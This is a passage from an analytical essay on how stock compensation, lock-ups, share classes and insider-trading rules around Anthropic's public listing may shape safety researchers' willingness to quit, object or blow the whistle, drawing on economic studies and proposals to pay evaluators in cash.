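| Close, 20 November: $88.30 | $44.15 million |

Between the first trade and the end of the next day, the employee's holding lost $11.6 million, or 21% of its value. The lock-up would have prevented them from selling most of it at any of these prices.

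A criticism that lowered the share price by 1% would cost this employee about $440,000. But the price could easily move by more than that on the same day for other reasons, so the employee might never know whether the criticism had affected it. MarketWatch suggested that the stock might keep drifting down simply because so many locked shares had yet to come onto the market.

Colleagues might be less forgiving of safety objections now that Anthropic is public. When it was private, employees couldn't tell how a delayed launch had affected the value of their stock, but now they can check the share price. If a researcher's objection delays a model and the shares fall 1% that afternoon, a colleague with $10 million in stock loses $100,000 and may blame the researcher, rightly or wrongly. A researcher might find it harder to stand up to many friends who plan to buy houses with their stock than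 to an executive.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that protecting its models from theft had delayed the training of its most advanced systems by more than a month, EconoTimes reported. The company also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue. Investors who read this before buying have less reason to be surprised by another delay, which may help a researcher who has to argue for one.

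### Class E shares

Anthropic also created a type of share for employees that pays them nothing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, set out five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one was for sale.

Class A is an ordinary share with one vote. Class N has the same economic rights but normally no vote, and goes mainly to business partners. The co-founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Class T allows the company's financially disinterested trustees to elect a majority of the board. Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class E holders can vote "only on certain limited matters" and have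 no economic rights.

The limited matters may be important. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trustees if the employees join them.

This gives employees some collective power over the founders, who apparently can't overrule the trustees by themselves. If the trustees tried to stop a dangerous project and the founders wanted to go ahead, employees could refuse to vote with the founders. But the outcome might affect the value of the employees' own stock. Founders and employees both have that financial stake, and together they could overrule the trustees, who don't.

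A Class E share can't act as golden handcuffs, because it has no monetary value to forfeit. If the vote ends when employment does, as the purpose of the shares suggests, a safety researcher who resigns gives up a small say in the outcome of such a dispute. One vote among thousands is unlikely to keep anyone at the company, though an organised group of safety staff might value their votes more.

### What staff may say about unreleased models

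Securities law restricts trading on important inside information and passing it to someone who trades on it, but it doesn't generally stop an employee from talking about an unreleased model. A researcher who knows that the next Claude model has failed a safety test and will be months late probably has important inside information. They can't sell their shares until the public knows, and they can't tell a friend to sell as a favour.

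In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered whether a whistleblower's tip broke insider-trading law. Ronald Secrist, a former officer of an insurance group, told the investment analyst Raymond Dirks that the group was committing massive fraud. Some of Dirks's clients sold their shares before the news came out. The court found that Secrist had not broken the law, because he wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally. Dirks was therefore not liable either. An Anthropic employee who warned the public and didn't trade would run even less risk of insider-trading liability.

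Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars a listed company from giving important information to selected investors before telling the public. It covers executives and others who speak to investors for the company. It isn't aimed at a researcher who posts something without permission.

The confidentiality agreement is the main restriction on the researcher, and it already applied before the listing. But Anthropic now has another reason to enforce it strictly, since a leak about a model could move the share price within minutes. Employees may also find it hard to tell a company policy from a legal duty, so a manager who warns that "we're a public company now" could silence someone who has the right to speak.

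Critics can break insider-trading law by selling shares before they reveal damaging information. Suppose a researcher knows that a colleague falsified a test result, sells 50,000 shares at $97.17, and gives the story to a newspaper the next day. If the price then falls 10%, the researcher has avoided a loss of about $486,000. The sale would probably be insider trading, and a court could order the researcher to give up the $486,000 and pay a civil penalty of up to three times that amount, about $1.46 million.

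A critic with inside evidence must therefore usually keep their shares until the evidence is public and bear any loss that follows, while someone who relies only on public facts can sell first. The law puts the critic with the more useful information at a disadvantage, although keeping the shares would make that critic easier to believe.

Before a listing, different rules limit what a company may publish to promote its shares, and companies commonly ask staff to be quiet too. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, so Evan Hubinger's September post about extinction risk appeared during this period.

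The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects Anthropic's staff if they report that the prospectus or a later filing misled investors about safety testing, but not if they only disagree with its emphasis. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger of AI "quite a lot" in the prospectus. But Anthropic warned investors in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it would be hard to show that the company hid the danger.

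### Will rich employees leave?

On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised a question that many people at the company must have been asking about their colleagues. There are good arguments for both answers.

The case for expecting an exodus is that people who can sell their stock need their jobs less. An employee with $10 million, roughly the median holding in the model above, could have sold around $1 million on the first day. Before tax, that equals five years' salary at a non-profit paying $200,000 a year. Employees could now afford to leave for a university or a charity, or to spend a year writing about what worries them.

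The opposite argument rests on unvested stock. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in the three years to July 2026, according to 董. Suppose a researcher joined in July 2023 with a $400,000 grant vesting over four years, and the share price has since risen a hundredfold, less than the valuation did because the company issued new shares. At the listing, one-sixth of the grant was still unvested and worth $6.7 million, nearly 17 times the value of the whole grant when the researcher joined. It vests at more than $830,000 a month until July 2027, and few people would resign before then.

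Both arguments can be right about different people. Money matters less to someone who already has a lot of it. A common assumption in economics is that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to a person. If *V* is the wealth someone keeps on leaving and *U* the unvested stock they forfeit, then staying until everything vests is worth

log₂(1 + *U*/*V*)

doublings, leaving aside salary and whatever a new employer would pay.

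| Employee | Keeps on leaving (*V*) | Forfeits (*U*) | Doublings forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hire, mostly vested | $10 million | $3 million | 0.4 |
| Recent hire | $1 million | $3 million | 2 |
| Early hire with large new grants | $10 million | $30 million | 2 |

The first two people forfeit the same $3 million, but the loss matters about five times as much to the recent hire. The listing should therefore make leaving easiest for people who joined early and have little left to vest. Anthropic can change that by giving them new grants, as in the last row, but grants to rich employees would have to be very large. OpenAI's 2025 retention awards, which reached several million dollars, would matter little to someone who has $100 million.

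A falling share price would also weaken employees' financial reason to stay. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, thinks Anthropic must now justify a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If it doesn't, a rival's offer could be worth more to employees with recent grants than the stock they would lose by leaving.

Leaving is also easier than speaking out. An employee who has sold all their shares no longer has to worry about the share price and can pay a good lawyer, but they also have far more to lose in a lawsuit over confidential information than when they had few assets besides their options. Most staff can't sell everything until late 2027, so for the next year even those who resign will usually still own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation.

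### The first weeks

There is little evidence yet about departures. By early December the shares had traded for only about two weeks, and there is no public count of how many employees had left. Even a low count would not show whether the listing will lead staff to leave, because so much of their stock was still locked or unvested. Anyone planning to leave has a financial reason to wait for the annual results, when the next 35% unlocks, so any wave of resignations is more likely in 2027.

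Some employees had also raised cash before the listing by selling part of their holdings privately to investors, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported. People who wanted only enough money to leave safely may have left before November, and those who sold and stayed had shown that a few million dollars was not enough to make them quit.

There is more evidence about the company's culture, though much of it comes from people who have left. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They said Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 people. Some now question whether that culture can survive in a public company.

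On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and was describing other people's opinions, so his remark is better evidence of outsiders' views of Anthropic than of its employees' views.

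An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson added, "We remain true to our vision", but did not address stock.

These accounts don't show that equity caused the strain. A company that hires thousands of people in a few years will take on many who care less about its founding purpose, even if it pays them entirely in cash. But valuable stock probably affects who applies. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who want the work more than the money. Candidates' motives are harder to judge in an interview now that they can all look up what the stock is worth.

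## What studies of other companies show about stock pay, quitting and reporting

Valuable stock influences who applies for a job, so its effect on people already in the job is hard to measure. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a research review for a Swedish government agency, describes an experiment in which participants chose between a fixed wage and pay linked to a share price, with the same expected value. Optimists were more likely to choose the share-linked pay. Surveys also suggest that employees with stock options mind risk less than those who receive only cash. So if employees with stock stay longer and complain less than others, the stock may be the cause, or they may have thought better of the company from the start.

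Economists try to get round this problem by finding stock that gained value or vested sooner for reasons unrelated to the people who held it. They have had much more success doing this in studies of quitting than in studies of reporting wrongdoing.

### Executives whose options vested early

In December 2004, US accounting rule-makers adopted FAS 123-R, a standard that required companies to count stock options as an expense, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on the old options by letting them vest at once, and 723 companies did. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) calculated in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* that this brought vesting forward by 19 months on average for chief executives. Those who left could keep an extra $0.8 million in options, about a year's worth of equity pay.

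Companies chose whether to vest early, so simply comparing those that did with those that didn't could mislead. A struggling company might have wanted to avoid the expense and also been losing its managers, or a board might have meant early vesting as a parting gift to someone already leaving. To address this, Jochem and colleagues used differences in when companies' financial years ended. Companies whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. They had set these dates long before the new rule, for reasons unrelated to whether their chief executive wanted to leave. Departures rose in the first group and then, a year later, in the second, as would be expected if early vesting caused them.

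When the share of options that vested early rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), the estimated yearly rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, estimated turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The increase was largest among chief executives whose options were most valuable or would otherwise have taken longest to vest.

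In an earlier version of the study, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) found that outside directors, who held little unvested stock, did not become more likely to leave. This makes it harder to argue that some other event was driving everyone out of these companies. The paper also explains why previous researchers had found no link between unvested stock and executive turnover. Boards may set longer vesting periods just when executives are getting better offers elsewhere, which would hide the effect.

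This is the strongest evidence that unvested stock keeps people in their jobs, but it doesn't show that they stay for good. In the 2015 version, turnover in the first group of companies came back down a year later, so many of those who left may just have been waiting for their stock to vest. The paper cites Angela Ahrendts, who announced in 2013 that she was leaving the fashion company Burberry for Apple, then stayed until an £8 million grant vested the following June. The estimates also apply only to companies whose decision depended on the deadline, and to executives, who are usually richer than the people they manage.

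The companies that lost executives later raised the pay of those who remained by 11% and paid new chief executives 32% more, compared with companies that had also brought vesting forward but lost no executives. A wave of resignations can therefore leave the people who stay with more pay to lose.

### Ordinary employees and the timing of departures

For ordinary staff, stock options seem mostly to postpone departures. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracks turnover at individual workplaces after companies made large option grants to a broad group of employees. In the grant year and each of the next two, turnover was lower by about 2% of the workforce. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested in full, 87% of that reduction reversed. A company with 1,000 employees would have had about 60 fewer departures in the first three years and 52 extra ones in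 the fourth.

Companies choose when to grant options, and they might do so when they expect staff to be happy, so low turnover after a grant may not be due to the options. Aldatmaz and colleagues therefore looked at how the stock market moved after the grant, which no single company controls. Unvested options are worth little if the market falls, so they should give staff a reason to stay only if it rises. Turnover fell only when the market had risen. Rising markets usually bring more job offers, which should have made people more likely to quit, so the result is hard to explain without the options.

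The data covered workplaces rather than people, so they did not show whether the employees who stayed were the ones with options. The vesting dates also had to be assumed. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) avoided both problems by using records on individual employees. According to Chen, they worked at Chinese companies listed in the United States. The quitting rate among option owners rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. The rise appeared only among people who left by choice, and it was larger when their options were worth more. Gong and colleagues estimate that vesting delayed these departures by three to five months.

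Balsam, Gifford and Kim (2007), in *The effect of stock option grants on voluntary employee turnover*, also found that fewer people resigned while their options were unvested, especially among those close to retirement. The studies' findings are consistent on the direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size differ. This is partly because a spike in resignations after a vesting date shows who put off leaving for a few months, but not who stayed several years because of stock.

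A researcher who decides in March that a model is too dangerous to release, but waits until August for stock to vest, may leave after the launch. At AI companies the wait can be much longer, because yearly refresh grants mean there is always more stock to come. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that repeated grants would have hidden some of the rebound in departures that they measured. Monthly vesting gives people less reason to wait for a particular day, because it removes the single large payment.

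### Option grants at companies that misreported

The main evidence that stock discourages reporting comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), which examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over misleading accounts against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. Posner's (2016) summary for the law firm Cooley gives the average option grants to ordinary employees.

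| Companies | Options granted, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without one | 2.44% |

Call and colleagues concluded that managers may use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. A false profit figure keeps the share price up, and employees with options gain as long as nobody exposes it.

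Comparing a company with itself in other years controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a habit of paying in options, but not for changes that come with the fraud. Chen cites research showing that companies grant more options after their shares have done well, when staff are most optimistic, and when executives think the shares are overpriced. A company that is faking its profits will often meet both conditions, so it might grant more options even if no manager is trying to buy silence. Grants during the violation were also only about 15% higher than before it.

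The gap between companies with and without a whistleblower is much wider, but its cause is less certain. Employees who distrust their managers may value options less and also be quicker to report those managers. The article acknowledges that its data do not show why anyone spoke or stayed silent. In a published discussion of the article, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research to rule out other explanations.

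Scheetz, Wall and Wilson point out in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions* that Call and colleagues also could not examine vesting. This gap matters especially for AI companies. Employees may have kept quiet because exposing wrongdoing would lower the value of options they already owned, or because they feared losing unvested options if the company fired them. A policy that lets employees keep their stock after dismissal would help only with the second problem.

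When bad news lowers the share price, options also lose proportionally more value than shares do. Someone with the right to buy at $40 a share loses the whole gain if the price falls 20%, from $50 to $40. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so a 20% fall from the $83 listing price would cost their holders only about 21% of their gain. For most long-serving Anthropic staff, options now behave almost like shares, and the motive to protect the price is weaker than it was for many employees in the misreporting study.

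Actual falls in share prices are often smaller. According to a University of Georgia account of earlier research by Call and two colleagues, shares in 81 companies did 2.84% worse than other shares in the five days around press reports of a whistleblower's allegations. The gap was 7.3% when the whistleblower alleged that managers had manipulated earnings.

Other research suggests that stock can influence ordinary business decisions as well as silence about fraud. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies managed their earnings more when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options. They did so through real decisions, such as when to spend money, rather than through bookkeeping. The link was weaker at companies that were monitored more closely. Such decisions are often lawful, which makes them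 a closer parallel than fraud to rushing a product through safety testing.

High pay alone may not make staff who check a company's work less willing to challenge it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of 384 US companies that linked higher total pay for junior accounting staff to better accounts. Higher pay may attract more capable people or give them a job worth protecting. Accountants who check the books are more like safety researchers than the average employee is, but the study looked at total pay, and most of a safety researcher's pay is stock.

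### Who exposes fraud and what they gain

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied what makes people come forward. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who exposed it first. Employees exposed 27, about 17% of those that the companies' own managers and directors had not revealed. Auditors exposed 10% of that group and the SEC 7%.

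More than a third of the 27 employees concealed their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because of their reports.

Some could also hope for a large reward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most readily available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. In three cases that had already settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

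Dyck and colleagues tested several other reasons why health-care staff might have reported more. Fewer of the lawsuits in health care were frivolous, which suggests that rewards did not merely encourage baseless claims. Employees in other regulated industries, who might feel a similar duty to the public, were not more likely to expose fraud. Employees did report more often in industries with fewer layers of management, where they could see more of what executives did, but the health-care gap remained after accounting for this.

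The comparison still depends on only 27 employees, and concern for patients might motivate nurses but not bankers. The sample also includes only frauds that came to light. An employee whose stock kept them quiet about a fraud that nobody else exposed would appear in neither this study nor the one by Call and colleagues.

Even so, the result gives some indirect support to the idea that stock keeps employees silent. If money can persuade employees to speak up, a similar amount can probably persuade them to stay quiet. But the rewards in health care were far larger than most ordinary employees' option holdings, so the result is little help in estimating how much stock it would take.

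Legal protection without a reward did not appear to make employees expose more fraud. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection for whistleblowers in 2002, the proportion of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%, though with so few cases the fall could be due to chance. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job does little for someone whose colleagues shun them and whose career has stalled. California's law for AI safety staff also protects whistleblowers without paying them, so it may have the same problem.

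Later work on whistleblower rewards finds both benefits and risks. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who found that state laws offering rewards can help deter fraud. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which managers who expect staff to report them for money stop telling staff about problems. That risk is serious in AI safety because researchers need early access to unreleased models and test results to do their jobs.

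### Experiments on the decision to report

Experiments can assign stock at random, so differences in behavior can't be explained by who chose to take it. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions*, compared managers with restricted and unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when large rewards were available, but less likely when they weren't. Safety staff usually have no such reward available, since nobody pays one for revealing a lawful danger.

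Scheetz and colleagues gave 211 people a scenario in which their stock options were either close to vesting or far from it, and either valuable or worthless at the current share price. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report fraud than those with worthless ones. If stock simply bought silence, the people with valuable options about to vest should have been the least willing of all. Willingness was also high among people with worthless options that vested far in the future.

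The study's explanation is that someone with a lot to lose wants to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. This matches the idea that stock gives employees a reason to warn managers early. But half of the option holders in the study said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal. Some may have been willing to report because they imagined selling first.

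Scheetz (2021), in *Restricted Stock is on the Rise*, found that the effect of vesting also depends on whether the company is listed or private. People tended to report more at listed companies when their stock vested further in the future, but less at private ones. If the same holds for AI companies, long vesting periods discourage reporting at OpenAI more than at Anthropic. However, this is only one result, and it comes from a hypothetical scenario, which is a poor guide to what people do when they could really lose a job or a house.

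### Applying the findings to AI safety staff

The findings on quitting probably apply to safety staff better than the findings on silence do, because losing unvested stock works much the same way everywhere. But the amounts at AI companies are much larger. Chief executives responded strongly to $0.8 million, about one year's equity pay. The safety researcher in the earlier example would give up $9 million after a year at the company, which is three years' equity pay at the current share price. This should make safety staff slower to leave and more afraid of dismissal, unless they have already vested so much that a few million dollars more matters little to them.

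If that researcher reported a danger openly and faced the same 82% risk as the named employees in the fraud study, the expected loss would be about $7.4 million. This figure is an upper limit, because some of those employees kept their jobs with different duties and would have continued vesting.

Employees may also overestimate what they stand to lose. Chen cites a survey in which junior and middle managers valued their options above the price given by the standard Black-Scholes formula. Executives tend to value theirs below that price. AI staff who have watched their company's valuation multiply may be even more likely to expect further gains, and so more reluctant to leave.

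Unvested stock is less effective at keeping employees when rivals compete for them, and companies seem to take this into account. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) found that companies cut their option grants when US states adopted a legal doctrine that made it harder for employees to move to a rival. The cuts were larger at companies that did a lot of research and had rivals nearby. Grants rose again when states later rejected the doctrine. California bans non-competes and San Francisco has many AI companies, so this research would lead us to expect large grants there.

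However, a rival's job offer is of little use to a researcher who objects to the whole race to build more capable AI. The turnover studies combine people who leave for a competitor with people who retire, retrain or go to a charity, so the average effect they find probably understates how much stock discourages that researcher from quitting.

Strong moral views should make stock matter less. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first stock vested, whereas Angela Ahrendts waited for hers to vest. But the same views can also keep people in their jobs, because someone who believes their safety work could prevent a disaster has a reason to stay and to avoid arguments that might get them removed from it. Observers would then blame stock for a silence that had more to do with keeping influence. People who think frontier AI companies should not exist also rarely apply to them, so safety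 staff there are likely to be more hopeful about their employer than safety researchers elsewhere.

Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the first revelation of a fraud. A warning about a lawful risk, such as AI development moving too fast, gives investors little new information, so safety staff have less reason to stay silent to protect the value of their vested stock.

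Yet employees also have reasons to report fraud that they don't have for reporting lawful risks. They may receive a reward, they have firmer legal protection, and they may fear prosecution if they say nothing. A wish to avoid legal liability seems to have played a part in 35% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues knew who the employee was. Fraud is also easier to recognise. Whether a company had the revenue it reported is a matter of fact, while two honest researchers can disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. That makes it easier for someone with a large stake in the company to settle on the convenient answer without deciding to hide anything.

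The main turnover and fraud studies all used listed companies, whose employees can normally sell vested stock on the open market. So these studies can't show how much it matters when a private company controls who may sell or threatens to cancel vested stock. The best evidence on those powers is still what happened at OpenAI.

AI companies could run better tests on their own staff. Because OpenAI changed its vesting cliff, employees who joined a few weeks apart had different amounts to lose by leaving early. Anthropic is releasing staff shares from its lock-up on dates that depend on its earnings reports, not on anyone's view of safety. A researcher with access to personnel records could check whether resignations, or critical posts on internal message boards, increase after such dates. An anonymous survey could collect people's reasons, though those most afraid to speak might also be afraid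 to answer.

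## Proposals to pay safety staff in cash or make them sell their stock

Paying safety staff in cash is the most direct way to stop stock from influencing them. Adam Scholl argued for this in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), a short post on LessWrong. He wrote that nearly everyone at an AI company receives much of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn of danger could lose huge sums by doing it. Scholl called this an "extreme conflict of interest" and thought companies could avoid it simply by paying these people in cash.

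### What it costs to say no

Suppose an evaluator holds $10 million in stock and concludes that a new model isn't safe to release. The company delays the launch, and the share price falls 5%. The evaluator loses $500,000, which is more than a year's salary for most safety researchers. One person's judgement rarely decides whether a company delays a launch, so the expected cost of a critical report is usually lower. If the report raises the chance of a delay from 20% to 60%, its expected cost to the evaluator is $200,000.

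Owning stock doesn't always give an evaluator a reason to favour release, because they also lose money if the model causes a disaster. Suppose a serious accident would cut the share price by 40%, or $4 million for this evaluator. If they thought only about their stock, they would favour the delay once they put the chance of an accident above 12.5%, since 12.5% of $4 million is $500,000.

But much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts Anthropic's value at its listing price at about $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 5% fall costs shareholders $75 billion and a 40% fall costs them $600 billion. If the accident would also do $2.4 trillion of damage to everyone else, the delay is worth its cost once the chance of an accident passes 2.5%. Between 2.5% and 12.5%, the evaluator gains from a release that is bad for the world. (Counting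 the benefits that customers would miss during the delay would raise the lower figure somewhat.)

### What cash pay leaves in place

An evaluator paid only in cash still has a financial reason to keep the job. The researcher described earlier is one year into a four-year stock grant that has tripled in value, owns $3 million in stock, has $9 million still to vest and earns a salary of $440,000. The company could have paid cash instead of stock, either $1 million a year, based on the grant's original value, or $3 million a year, based on its current value. The last column shows what the researcher would give up over three years by moving to a non-profit job with a salary of $200,000.

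| Form of pay | Loss if the share price falls 5% | Cost of leaving for the non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | $600,000 | $9.72 million |
| Cash at the original value | $0 | $3.72 million |
| Cash at the current value | $0 | $9.72 million |

Either kind of cash pay removes the researcher's stake in the share price, but the researcher gives up less money by leaving only if the cash is less than the stock would have paid. If a company matched the stock's growth in full, an evaluator would no longer have reason to fear a lower share price but would still fear dismissal just as much.

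Loyalty to colleagues would also remain. If 100 colleagues each hold $10 million in stock, a delay that lowers the price by 5% costs them $50 million in total, even if the evaluator holds none.

### Cost, scope and standing

Unlike most start-ups, the largest AI companies could afford to pay their evaluators in cash. Replacing $1.5 million of stock a year for each of 100 evaluators, based on OpenAI's average in 2025, would cost a company $150 million a year. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, more than 800 times that amount. Paying all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees this way would cost about $8 billion a year, a serious expense even for Anthropic. A company could also sell new shares to investors and pay staff from the proceeds, which would dilute existing owners about as much as giving the same shares to employees.

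Keeping pay equal over time is harder. An evaluator who accepted $1 million a year in cash would feel underpaid next to a colleague whose stock had tripled. The company could put the money into a broad stock market fund, which would give the evaluator some growth without much of a stake in the employer. Its returns still wouldn't match the recent gains in OpenAI or Anthropic stock, and applicants who expect those gains to continue would see the offer as a pay cut.

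Deciding who counts as an evaluator is also hard. A narrow rule would cover the people who run safety tests and write the risk reports, but executives have more influence over a release. Each Anthropic founder held about $19.9 billion in stock at the listing price, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them nearly $1 billion. Paying evaluators in cash might make their warnings more reliable without making the founders more willing to act on them.

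A broader rule could cover executives and all technical and policy staff, but it would cost far more and remove one of the main attractions of working at a fast-growing company. A narrow rule would require engineers who moved to the safety team to give up stock, which might discourage such moves. The company would also have to say exactly who assesses each risk and who makes the final decision. Outsiders would benefit from knowing this even if nobody's pay changed.

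Some people think safety staff should own stock so that their colleagues accept them as equals. When a safety evaluator who owns stock recommends a costly delay, colleagues can see that the evaluator will lose money too. A commenter on a post by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, imagined telling colleagues that "we're in the same boat". The commenter thought visible independence was better when speaking to the public, because outsiders struggle to tell which statements serve the company's interests.

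One reply is that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how much money the evaluator stands to lose. The company could decide in advance what to do at each level of risk. But such rules are hard to write and companies can revise them, so an evaluator's standing with colleagues will probably continue to matter.

But owning stock makes evaluators more believable only when they say a model is unsafe. It gives people a reason to doubt them when they say a model is safe, which they probably do much more often, since companies release far more models than they abandon.

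### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept stock

Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He also thought Anthropic might have to drop out of the AI race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity when he might have to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

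Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Equity could bias his estimates of risk, and even if they were accurate, it could give him interests that differed from the world's. He thought refusing equity would do much to solve the problem, although people paid only in cash may also avoid making trouble.

Still, the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate much of it, and he thought many people who shared his aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their stock. He was unusually open about also wanting security, freedom to choose his later work, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children.

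He planned to accept the equity for now and keep reviewing the decision. He would sell it or give it up if he changed his mind about the costs and benefits, or if the situation changed, for example through developments in AI or his gaining more influence at Anthropic. He also meant to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock fall. He acknowledged that he would have a conflict of interest even before anything vested, because he would receive the stock if he stayed.

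The weakness of this plan is that Carlsmith named no job, date or event that would make him sell, so he would still hold the stock when judging whether his conflict of interest had become serious. People also tend to gain stock and influence together, so the decision to sell gets more expensive as it becomes more important. A promise to sell before taking any role in approving launches would be harder to put off.

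Carlsmith also considered different versions of these policies. Paying all AI company staff in cash would remove this conflict for executives as well as researchers. Companies could instead pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable with everyone else's. He distinguished both policies from paying safety staff much less than their colleagues or pressing them to refuse stock voluntarily. He worried that lower pay would put off strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also care about money, and he was unsure which policy would be best to promote.

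At OpenAI's 2025 average, a safety researcher who refused all stock would give up more than three-quarters of their pay, while the executives who received the researcher's reports would keep their own stock. This is a good argument against leaving each researcher to decide whether to refuse stock.

An Anthropic employee with equity commented that they doubted it affected their decisions much. They could hardly remember thinking about their stock when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They considered friends, status and the wish to keep a good job much stronger influences, and thought that even living in Berkeley or San Francisco had perhaps ten times the effect of their equity. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

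The employee accepted that outsiders had little reason to take their word for it. The employee may well be right about the social pressure, but that is a reason to address it as well as pay, and companies can change how staff are paid far more easily than they can change staff friendships. No frontier AI company seems to have adopted the proposal to pay evaluators in cash instead of equity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all offered equity in the safety job listings described earlier.

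### Selling stock or stepping aside

A company could instead keep paying evaluators in stock and require them to sell it as soon as it vests. They would share in any growth in the stock's value before vesting, so their pay would be less likely to fall behind their colleagues'.

In the example above, however, only $3 million of the researcher's $12 million grant has vested. If the researcher sold all the vested stock, a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $450,000 instead of $600,000, because they would still have $9 million in unvested stock. Forced sales help most with long-serving staff who have large vested holdings and few new grants.

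Evaluators required to sell their shares would also need a buyer. At OpenAI, they would have to wait for a tender offer unless the company agreed to buy the shares. At Anthropic, the lock-up delays most sales until 2027. After that, evaluators could sell through preset schedules like those Anthropic considered in 2026. No frontier AI company is known to require its safety staff to sell.

Selling stock may not remove a conflict of interest if other ties to the company remain. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute, in 2024. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky was among the people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was trying to convert the equity into cash. Karnofsky (2024) answered in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International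 Peace* that his wife had no current plan to sell all of her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that selling would make little difference, because nobody would consider him impartial while his wife ran an AI company.

Karnofsky relied mostly on disclosure and on limits to his power. He explained in the same reply that his new job gave him no authority over grants. This resembles recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision.

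Recusal works well on a board where only one director has an interest in the decision, but it would work badly at an AI company where nearly everyone owns stock. If Anthropic excluded anyone with more than $10 million from decisions to release a model, it might exclude about 2,800 people by the estimate of staff wealth given earlier, including most of its experienced staff. Recusal is practical only if other qualified people can take over. None of the leading AI companies has published a rule that applies recusal to safety decisions.

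### Donation pledges

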